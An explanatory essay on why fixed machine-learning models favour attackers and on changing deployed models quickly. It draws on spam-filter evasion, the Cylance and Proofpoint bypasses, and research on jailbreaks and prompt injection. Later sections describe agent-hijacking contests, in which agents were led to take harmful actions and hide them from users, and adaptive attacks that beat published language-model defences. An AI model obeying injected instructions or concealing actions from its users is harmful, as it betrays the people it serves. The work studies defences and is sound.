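# Algorithmic Agility: Static Machine-Learning Systems as Targets, and the Case for Changing Them

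## What is a static machine-learning system, and what is algorithmic agility?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from a large body of examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those examples. During deployment, people run the trained program on new inputs. A static model keeps the same parameters and decision rule after deployment. Attackers can study such a model for as long as they like, and an attack that works against it will keep working. Algorithmic agility is the ability to change a deployed model or its defences quickly and safely when attackers have learned to beat them.

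A spam filter is simple enough to show all the parts. Suppose an email provider holds a million old messages, each with a label, spam or legitimate. Training gives every word a weight: positive for words that turn up mostly in spam, negative for words that turn up mostly in ordinary mail. The deployed filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message. In symbols, the score of a message x is

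s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is that word's weight. The filter blocks the message when s(x) is above a threshold t. The points where the score equals t form the decision boundary, the surface between what the filter blocks and what it delivers. For this filter the boundary is flat. A neural network usually has a far more crooked one, which nobody can write down in a line, but in a static model it stays where training left it.

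### Adversarial inputs

Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2.5, "winner" 2.0 and "claim" 1.5, and the threshold is 4. A message with all three words scores 6.0, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" (−1.0), "invoice" (−0.8) and "thanks" (−0.7), the score falls to 3.5 and the filter lets the message through with its offer unchanged. The altered message is an adversarial input, which is an input built to make a model err or break its rules.

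The trick is about as old as commercial machine-learning spam filters. AI Village, a community of security researchers, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the oldest attack on an AI system in production was probably a "word packing" attack on the security company Sophos's spam filter in 2003. In its survey of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) dates the first research on adversarial inputs for linear spam filters to 2004, and an effective general method against neural networks to 2013. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Real attackers often don't use mathematical methods, though. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, in which the attackers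 had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

One attack specific to language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer tried to rule out, such as instructions for causing harm. NIST cites a case in which chatbots censored a forbidden word in plain English but gave the harmful information when the user drew the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

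In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text a model is processing so that they override those of the developer or user. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an email or web page can carry commands to the assistant that reads it.

### What the attacker knows

A spammer with white-box access knows everything about the filter, including its weights. They add the words with the most negative weights to a message until its score falls below the threshold. Against a neural network, the equivalent is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output most, and change the input in that direction.

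An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Our spammer can open an account with the provider and send test messages to it. They start with a message that the filter only just blocks, add one word, and see whether the message arrives. If it does, the word has a negative weight. By repeating this with other words, the spammer can build a good list of padding words without seeing any weights or scores. Such attacks are harder when the model returns only a verdict than when it also returns a score, but NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

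Some attackers avoid most of the queries by training a substitute model on mail they have collected themselves. They build a white-box attack against the substitute and send the result to the real target. When an attack built against one model, or one version of a model, also works against another, this is called transfer. Researchers beat the security company Proofpoint's email protection system in roughly this way, using what they learned from a "shadow" model they had trained. Transfer is common because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. According to research summarised by NIST, how well it works depends on how vulnerable the target already is and how complex the substitute is.

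An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and designs the attack around it. Suppose the provider notices that spammers hide their padding words in white text on a white background, and starts to strip hidden text before scoring. Spammers who carry on as before now fail, but an adaptive one moves the same words into a visible fake quoted reply at the foot of the message. The new defence would have looked excellent in a test against last month's spam. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

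Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know this much. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. Designs leak through captured equipment or former staff and are expensive to replace, whereas a key is short and quick to change. Applied to machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the attacker knows the model's architecture, training method and defences.

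It is less clear what then serves as the key. The parameters are the obvious candidate, but a large model has billions of them, they are expensive to produce, and every answer the model gives reveals a little about its boundary.

### An idea from cryptography

Agility as a security property comes from cryptography, where engineers learned that any algorithm they build into a product may later have to be removed. *Towards a maturity model for crypto-agility assessment* (2022) traces the idea to Bryan Sullivan, who around 2009 proposed writing software that did not depend on one particular hash function, a routine that condenses data into a short fingerprint. Sullivan's example was MD5.

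A few years later, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*. Under these guidelines, a protocol has algorithm agility when it can move easily from one set of algorithms to a better one over time (Housley, 2015). To make this possible, each message, or some setting shared by both sides, must identify the algorithm in use, and the software must be modular so that programmers can add a new algorithm. The two sides also need a protected way to agree on an algorithm, because otherwise an attacker can interfere with the negotiation and push them back to a weak one (a downgrade attack). Ideally, somebody can also measure how many users have moved to the new algorithm.

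Even so, changes are slow, as *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 had a 56-bit key, which became vulnerable to guessing as computers grew more powerful. Triple DES was introduced as a stopgap in 1999, and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) was introduced as the proper replacement for DES in 2001, but Triple DES remained permitted until 2024. Researchers found the first serious weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST now recommends completing the move away from it by the end of 2030. Housley attributes much of the delay to administrators' reluctance to switch off a weak algorithm while some customer's equipment may still depend on it.

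Cryptographers do not fully agree on what agility is. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (2026) calls the definition ambiguous in both research and practice. It distinguishes agility in a computing system, which means replacing algorithms without disruption, from agility in an organisation, which means letting administrators change policy without calling in developers. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) adds two conditions for a whole country: someone must be able to detect that a change is due, and a trusted replacement must be available.

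The phrase "algorithmic agility" has no settled definition in machine learning. Here, as defined at the start, it means the ability to change a deployed model or its defences quickly and safely when attackers have learned to beat them. How quick a change must be depends on how fast attackers work. A monthly update is fast enough against an attack that takes a year to develop, but too slow against one that takes an afternoon. "Safely" means that the change should not block legitimate mail, revive an old weakness or give the attacker a new way in. The two conditions for countries also apply, since a provider that cannot tell that spammers have beaten its filter has no reason to change it, and one with nothing better to install gains little by changing.

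### Where the analogy fails

Machine learning is worst off on the last of those conditions. Cryptographers usually have an unbroken algorithm in reserve, or can at least use a longer key, where each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Spam filters and neural networks have no setting comparable to key length. If the provider retrains its filter on this month's mail, "meeting" and "invoice" will probably get negative weights again, because they still appear mostly in ordinary messages. The old padding will then still work, even though the filter has new parameters. The weakness comes from the task, the data and the method of learning, and the replacement shares all of them.

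An attacker also gets more useful information from a spam filter than from a cipher. A good cipher can process any amount of data without revealing its key, and its output is useless to anyone who doesn't have the key. A spam filter has to classify every message from every stranger, and an attacker can succeed without recovering its parameters by finding one message that it misclassifies.

Housley observed in 2015 that cryptographic algorithms seldom fail without warning; most weaken gradually, so engineers can plan their replacement. A machine-learning defence can go from apparently sound to useless as soon as a new attack is found. NIST explains the contrast by saying that modern cryptography often relies on formal proofs of security, whereas widely used learning algorithms have none, so defenders adopt a measure because it appears to work. This somewhat overstates the role of proof in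 cryptography, since nobody has proved AES unbreakable and confidence in it rests largely on years of failed attempts to break it. But published defences for machine learning have no comparable record of withstanding attacks.

A provider that runs its own filter can replace it overnight without asking anyone, whereas an internet protocol changes only when both ends of the connection do. The obstacle to changing a model usually lies in the provider's own systems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes systems in which other software depends on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, so engineers have to keep old versions running beside new ones. They cannot issue a quick patch, and known vulnerabilities persist for long periods. A new spam filter is also harder to check than a new version of a cipher standard, which has an exact specification to meet.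 The old and new filters will disagree about some legitimate messages, and someone has to find out which.

### Four kinds of change

Retraining fits the model's parameters to newer data, and the model is then static until the next retraining. The provider might add last week's spam or use adversarial training, which means generating attacks against the filter and adding them to the training data with the correct labels. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts from a typical case in which a company deploys a model that resists the attacks known at the time, and a research group later publishes a new type. The company then wants to defend against the new type quickly without losing its protection against the earlier attacks.

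In switching, the provider keeps several models ready and changes which one it uses. It could have one filter that checks words, another that checks links and a third that checks the sender's history. Switching borrows from moving target defence in network security, where defenders keep changing details such as network addresses so that an attacker's reconnaissance goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) explains that designers of a moving target defence have to decide what to move, how and when. Switching can be combined with retraining. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), for example, replaces its whole pool of models with a new pool after a fixed number of queries.

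A randomised defence makes the response to each input depend on a fresh random draw. The filter might ignore a random third of the words in every message, so padding that gets a message through in a test may fail in the real mailing. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the draw is the closest thing to a key that can change in a moment. But the odds stay fixed, so an attacker can still look for padding that is likely to work.

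The remaining option is to respond to attacks as they appear. The provider uses a few examples of a new attack to write a rule or update a guard classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. People who work on language models call this rapid response when it happens quickly. A stateful defence, which remembers earlier inputs, can step in sooner. For example, an account that sends itself 400 nearly identical messages in an hour is probably looking for the boundary, whatever each message scores. All of these responses depend on a person or monitor noticing the attack.

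### Attack and ordinary drift

Models also go out of date when nobody is attacking them. People start to write about a new product, a holiday comes round, or a company changes the layout of its invoices, and the filter's weights no longer fit the mail. This is called drift, or distributional shift, and it is the usual reason for retraining. The spammer's padding also changes the mail, but it is a response to the filter. If the filter had used different weights, the spammer would have picked other words, but the drift would have happened anyway.

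The difference between drift and an attack affects what an update can achieve. Under drift, last week's mail is a fair sample of next week's, so a filter that does well on one will probably do well on the other. An attacker, however, looks for messages that the sample lacks. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, trained a detector against an attacker who had half of the available ways of altering a malicious program. White-box attacks succeeded in 8.7% of attempts when limited to that half, and in 91.3% when they could use the full set.

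Routine updates for drift can help an attacker. NIST gives the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour shifts. An attacker who feeds in false readings during that period can teach the detector to accept them. This is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Average accuracy does not reliably show whether a provider is facing drift or an attack. A successful new attack may account for a tiny share of the mail and hardly change the average, while a harmless change in how people write can change it a lot.

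## Why does a model that never changes favour the attacker?

People who test a machine-learning model usually take every test input from the same source as the training data and pick each one independently, so one input gives no hint of the next. If a spam filter misses 2% of 10,000 test messages chosen this way, it will probably miss about 2% of later spam too, provided the later spam meets the same two conditions. An attacker can break either condition. Most research on adversarial inputs deals with attackers who break the first by making slight changes to ordinary inputs. The changed inputs still look much like the training data but no longer come from the same source. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, argued that researchers had neglected the second condition, independence.

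Even robustness tests usually use independently chosen inputs. A researcher takes random images from a test set, searches for the most damaging small change to each, and reports how often the search succeeds. This measures the worst change to an average image. An attacker who also chooses the image can find one that the model gets wrong and use it every time.

### One mistake, repeated

The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. They send ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then keep sending the input that caused it. Goodfellow built on the "test set attack" that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

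Let r be the model's error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of inputs the attacker can send. The first mistake takes 1/r tries on average, just as a six takes six rolls of a die on average. That leaves m − 1/r inputs, all of which can be copies of the mistake. The share of errors is therefore

(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example has r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the size of the test set in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The search takes about 50 tries and the attack succeeds on the other 9,950 inputs, so a model that was 98% accurate in testing is wrong about 99.5% of the time.

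As m grows, the search becomes a negligible part of the total, so the share of errors approaches 100% for any r above zero. To keep that share to 5% when m is 10,000, the search would have to take 9,500 inputs, which requires an r of 1/9,500, or roughly 0.0001. Goodfellow thought that on many tasks no fixed model could reach this, because some inputs are ambiguous. For example, a hastily written digit may be a 1 or a 7, and nobody can tell which from the image alone.

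Even 0.0001 is too lenient a target. The formula treats every search as if it took the average time, but some attackers are lucky early, and the unlucky ones can't do worse than zero. Allowing for this, the expected share of errors is

1 − (1 − (1 − r)ᵐ) / (rm)

At r = 0.02, the share of errors is still 99.5%. At r = 0.0001 it is about 37%, because most attackers find a mistake within 10,000 tries and have thousands of inputs left to repeat it. Keeping it to 5% requires an r of about 0.00001, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure.

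### Defences that keep the rule fixed

Adversarial training makes a model resist small alterations to its inputs. But it generally does not reduce the model's errors on unaltered inputs, and often increases them, which helps an attacker find one sooner. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer to a given input, so if a certified filter misjudges a message, it is guaranteed to misjudge slight variations of it too.

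Another option is abstention, in which the model declines to answer when its confidence is low. This lowers r by removing many likely mistakes, but the attacker needs only one that remains. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tested SelectiveNet, a neural network designed to abstain, on eight handwritten letters. It declined 21% of ordinary examples and got 0.02% wrong. They then took one misclassified example of each letter, made 3,000 copies with a tiny change to a single pixel in each, and put the copies into a second test, where SelectiveNet declined 24% of inputs and had an error rate of 76.78%. Its rule for abstaining was fixed in training, so it did not adjust when many near-identical letters appeared.

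Randomness seems a more promising defence, since a mistake may not happen twice, but an attacker can still succeed by sending the same input many times. If a spam message has a 60% chance of getting past the filter that ignores a random third of the words, the spammer can't rely on any single copy, but about 6,000 of 10,000 copies will arrive. Goodfellow showed that if a randomised model's most likely answer to an input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so an attacker who keeps sending that input will cause errors at least 50% of the time. To prevent this, the model's most likely answer must be right on every input the attacker might find.

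Fixed randomness does make the attacker's work harder. They have to send each candidate several times to estimate how often it succeeds, then decide whether to use it or look for a better one. Later experiments on randomised defences measured how much this helps the defender.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack on one may not work every time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that use software tools on a user's behalf. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers removed exact duplicates before counting, so these rates measure how often people found a new attack. When the organisers reran a sample of the successful attacks,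 those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model at least half the time. A 0.5% success rate for new attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed once somebody has found one that works.

### A defence that remembers

Goodfellow concluded that a model must keep changing after deployment, and gave a deliberately simple example called the memorisation defence. The classifier stores every input it has seen and abstains when one is repeated, so a spammer can use a successful message only once. With r = 0.02, sending 10,000 different messages gets about 200 delivered, compared with 9,950 when the spammer can repeat a successful message against a fixed classifier. No fixed classifier with the same r can do as well against repetition.

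Abstaining on duplicates harms honest people who send them. If one legitimate email goes to two people and both their mail programs query the filter, the filter will abstain the second time. If abstaining means treating the message as spam, a newsletter with 50,000 subscribers will reach only one of them. Spammers can also change a word in each copy. The defender can respond by rejecting near matches, but this risks catching more honest mail. Later stateful defences addressed this problem of altered copies.

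White-box access defeats the memorisation defence. The attacker searches a private copy of the model until they have 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies, which takes about 500,000 ordinary inputs at r = 0.02. They then send each misclassified input once, so none repeats and the filter is wrong every time. Goodfellow hoped for a defence that changes so unpredictably that an attacker who knows everything about the model today soon loses track of it, but did not propose one.

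Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a defender who moves last can beat even an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. The defender trains the classifier, the attacker chooses a whole batch of inputs, and the defender then decides which of them to decline. Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and it declines the inputs on which the two disagree. If the batch contains thousands of copies of one input that the first classifier gets wrong, the correct rule meets both conditions, so the algorithm continues until it has declined them. With n training examples and n new inputs, the error rate and the share of honest inputs declined both stay below roughly √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where d measures the complexity of the rules the defender considers.

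This guarantee requires that the inputs arrive in batches or that the defender can withdraw decisions later. The proof also assumes that one of the rules under consideration is exactly right. If the best available rule has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee keeping both rates below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. Still, the result supports Goodfellow's main point, because the defender succeeds by setting part of the rule after the attacker has acted. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), which describes a defence that adapts during use, calls this the "last move advantage".

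Goodfellow acknowledged that engineers have a good reason to freeze their models. They can test a fixed model thoroughly before release, but they can't verify in advance that it will stay reliable through an endless series of updates. He also doubted that change would be enough by itself. However often a model changes, its decision boundary has to stay close to the correct one, or it will fail on ordinary inputs. He expected a successful defence to combine change with abstention, requests for correct labels on suspicious inputs, and limits on how many queries each user can make.

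### When failed attempts are expensive

The repeated-mistake attack works only if attackers can make many attempts, see the results and face little penalty for failure. Goodfellow gave an example where this is doubtful. An intruder at a secure building wears glasses with a pattern designed to make the face-recognition system at the entrance mistake the wearer for an authorised person. If the glasses fail, a guard may arrest the intruder, and coming back in different glasses makes an arrest more likely, so fifty attempts are not feasible. The usual robustness figure is useful in this case because it measures the share of people who could get in with the right glasses.

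The opposite case is a fake-image detector that is 99% accurate. A propagandist can upload fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones it flags. If it misses one fake in a hundred, about a hundred uploads should be enough to get one through. Almost any fake that passes is useful, because many different images could damage the same politician. People may then trust the image more than they would have if no detector existed.

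If the manufacturer sells the door's system openly, the intruder can also buy one, test glasses on it at home until a pair works, and then go to the door only once.

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr put the price of failure into a formula. An attacker pays a small cost c₀ for every query and a much larger cost c_flagged for each one that the system flags as bad, because the operator may then suspend the account. The total is

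cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where each Q is a number of queries. They examined the standard algorithms for attacking a model that returns only its decision, and found that the system would flag between 50% and 84% of the queries. They then redesigned the algorithms to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new versions needed only moderately more unflagged queries, while the most extreme needed 350 to 1,400 times as many.

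An attacker can sometimes send many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that one account on the social network X can post up to 2,400 times a day. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries that stealthier attacks still produce are more than enough to alert a defender.

Reusing a successful message makes the earlier failures easier to afford. At r = 0.02, a spammer has about 49 messages blocked before one gets through. If each failure costs an account worth $1, the search costs $49, a high price for delivering one advert. Spread over nearly 10,000 deliveries, it is about half a cent each. Bans therefore deter someone who can reuse a success less, unless the defender also investigates the blocked messages and notices what the spammer is doing.

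Attacks are also harder when they are targeted, meaning that the model must give a specific wrong answer. Goodfellow roughly estimates that this divides r by k, the number of possible answers. With ten classes and r = 0.02, the attacker needs about 500 tries to find a suitable mistake, and can still cause errors on 95% of 10,000 inputs. In speech recognition, every possible sentence is a separate answer, so waiting for a chosen sentence to come up by luck is hopeless. The floor for a fixed random classifier also drops from one half to 1/k.

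But skilled attackers don't have to rely on luck. Each task in the agent-hijacking contest required participants to make an agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and most tasks also required the agent to hide the action from the user. Participants still found 8,648 successful attacks. They had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action to cause.

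### Fewer mistakes or more change?

Gilmer and colleagues drew a different lesson from the test set attack, which works against every defence with a non-zero test error. They noted that many published defences increase that error, and concluded that designers should assume a rise in test error makes a system less secure. In their view, a model that makes mistakes on a smaller volume of the inputs open to an attacker should be harder to attack, so designers should reduce errors across a wide range of realistic inputs.

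One of their experiments shows why they distrusted narrower measures. They tested the leading defence for a set of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes to pixel brightness, but when they drew a line across each digit at a random angle, finding one that fooled the model took a median of six queries.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented in one section, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security. He thought it mattered more whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the model's error. The method produces one altered image from each original, so its results occupy no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong. The paper also cites a result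 on an artificial dataset where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

When the error rate r is small, the expected share of errors depends almost entirely on rm, where m is the number of inputs the attacker can send before the model changes. Halving either r or m therefore has the same effect. If a defender reduces r from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the attacker still has 10,000 inputs, the share of errors falls from 99.5% to about 57%. If the defender also replaces the model after every 1,000 inputs, it falls to about 9%. Greater accuracy gives only temporary protection unless the defender also changes the model.

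This calculation assumes that each new model correctly handles the input that fooled the old one. That assumption can easily fail in the spam example, because a retrained filter is likely to treat the padding words "meeting" and "invoice" as signs of legitimate email again. The calculation also assumes that the attacker finds mistakes by chance. An attacker using a method such as the fast gradient sign method starts with a much higher r, and lowering the error rate on ordinary inputs may do little to reduce it.

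### One attack, many sites

If 1,000 companies run the same spam filter, a message that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at all of them. The attacker has to find that message only once but can profit from it 1,000 times, so attacks that would lose money against a single company become worthwhile. In 2003, security specialists raised a similar concern about networks in which every computer runs identical software, which they called monocultures.

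One attack can work on several models even if they aren't identical. Companies often train new models on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation, and the new models can inherit its weaknesses. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how far a group of models has weaknesses in common. They counted how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a chosen share of the group, then divided by the size of the group. The result is 0.05 if one input defeats all of a group of twenty, and 1 if every model needs its own attack.

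In one experiment, twenty digit classifiers with varied designs were trained further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. Afterwards, substantially fewer attacks were needed to defeat 85% of the group, although attacks succeeded about as often as before against each classifier separately. A company that tested only its own model would have missed the difference. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus also scored lower than the groups of models they came from. These tests assumed white-box access, which anyone has to a model whose parameters are public.

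In the agent contest, some attacks written by people worked across many scenarios and models. In one template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With minor changes in wording, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

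Researchers also debate monoculture where there is no attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many employers or lenders adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each one alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. This argument concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, so it doesn't address the concern that attackers can reuse their work.

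A shared model does have one advantage for defenders. If a single vendor runs the filter for all 1,000 companies, it can fix a weakness everywhere after one report of a new attack. People who have downloaded the model or distilled their own from it remain vulnerable until they fix their copies themselves.

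## What has happened when attackers worked against fixed defences?

The earliest evidence comes from spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data don't depend on what the algorithm does. Spammers break this assumption by rewriting their messages to get past the filter, so a filter can become much worse soon after deployment. At the time, engineers could only rebuild it by hand each time.

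Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game. The spammer picks the best strategy against the existing filter, and the defender predicts that strategy and builds the optimal filter against it. In spam experiments, this filter did much better than one trained in the standard way. But Lowd and Meek objected in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that the spammer in the model knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the adjustment. An adaptive spammer would notice that messages had stopped arriving and work out a new strategy.

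### Good words against spam filters

Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer must add to a blocked message to get it delivered. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like the filter described earlier, both added up weights, most of them for words. The naive Bayes filter set each weight from how often the word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter adjusted all its weights together to separate the two as well as possible. These are the smallest numbers of added words that got half of the blocked spam through:

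| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word lists | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
| Query the filter for any good words | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Query the filter for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The guesses that worked were words common in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the mailing. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

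In ordinary testing, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could query it needed far fewer words to get a message past it. Its weights were more extreme, and the feature most indicative of legitimate mail supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. This fits Goodfellow's view that how easily an attacker can find errors matters more than how many there are.

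Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, also from 2005, defines the general problem as learning enough about a classifier to attack it, which may require much less than learning the whole classifier. It gives efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers such as these spam filters.

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could hide the words in plausible sentences. A filter could also give wrong answers at random, but spammers could repeat each query and average the results. Before retraining, the attacks made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining on messages that contained the added words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

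That is encouraging for algorithmic agility, but the test favoured the defenders in two ways. They had thousands of correctly labelled examples of the attack and could give them extra weight in training. The spammers also kept using their old word lists instead of querying the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining on mail that spammers have written also gives them a chance to poison the filter.

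### One weakness in a malware detector

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found much the same weakness in Cylance, BlackBerry's antivirus product, which used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. According to the firm's report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), one supposed advantage of such products was that a model could last for years without updates.

Cylance's product ran on customers' computers, so Skylight's researchers, who said they were not AI experts, could examine their own copy and score as many files as they liked without the company noticing. The model converted each file into about 7,000 features and gave it a score from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the safest. Many features depended on text inside the file, and anyone can add text to a program without changing what it does.

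The researchers also found a short list of exceptions for legitimate programs, including a popular video game. They guessed that Cylance had wrongly blocked the game, added an exception, and later retrained the model to recognise it. If so, correcting one kind of mistake had made another possible, because the model now treated text from the game as strong evidence that a file was safe. Adding that text to a known hacking tool raised its score from −852 to +999.

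Skylight reported that the same text worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a larger sample of 384. BlackBerry's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that the attack took little effort and that unsophisticated attackers could use it.

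BlackBerry (2019) replied three days after Skylight published its findings. It denied that the bypass was universal, saying the technique defeated only one of several protective components in certain circumstances. Skylight, however, had run altered malicious programs on computers with Cylance installed, and nothing had stopped them. BlackBerry added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It fixed the scoring on its own servers first and promised an update for customers' computers within days. The company described machine-learning models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

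The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text from working and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the model through the remaining features, and it advised customers to use other kinds of protection as well.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that a testing company, SE Labs, had tried Skylight's technique and some others on the updated product, which blocked every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its account doesn't give the number of files. The next day, Skylight said that its original attack still worked on the home edition, seven weeks after publication. Although a fix had been ready quickly, that edition had not received it.

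### A copied email filter

The attackers in the Cylance case had the model itself, but Pearce and Landers (2019) showed in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* that a filter's scores can be enough for an attack. The Proofpoint email system they targeted wrote detailed scores into hidden message headers. If a message went to an address that did not exist, another mail server might return it to the sender with the scores attached.

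Pearce and Landers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter. *ProofPoint Evasion*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's database of attacks on AI systems, describes how they searched the copy for influential words. For example, "asset" and "tyson" made an email look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look less safe. They then wrote malicious emails that received good scores from the real system. The entry gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably this worked.

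NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) added the weakness to the US government's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint rated the severity as low in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The company said the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine played no part in detecting malware. It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before that mail reached a server that would return it, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

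Proofpoint mainly argued that a copy trained on old scores would be of little use because its defences kept changing. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores continuously and separately for each recipient. The argument makes sense for the newer engine, since an email that gets past one person's filter may not get past another's, although the company offered no test results. It is less convincing for the five-minute updates, because if Proofpoint was already making them in 2019, they did not stop Pearce and Landers from getting good scores.

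### Twelve defences for language models

Developers often test language-model defences on a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 12 published defences this way. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

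Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four families of attack. Each is a loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising attempts.

Gradient attacks use the model's internals to estimate which words to replace. They are unreliable for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and the team used them against only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and is trained to favour the kinds that score well. The team also gave this model the part of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. In a search attack, one language model rewrites the best attempts so far and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth family was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with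 $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. RPO searches automatically for extra prompt wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Nasr and colleagues tested the first two on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which attackers try to hijack an AI agent. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. RPO is meant to prevent jailbreaks, so they tested it on a set of harmful requests, where reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

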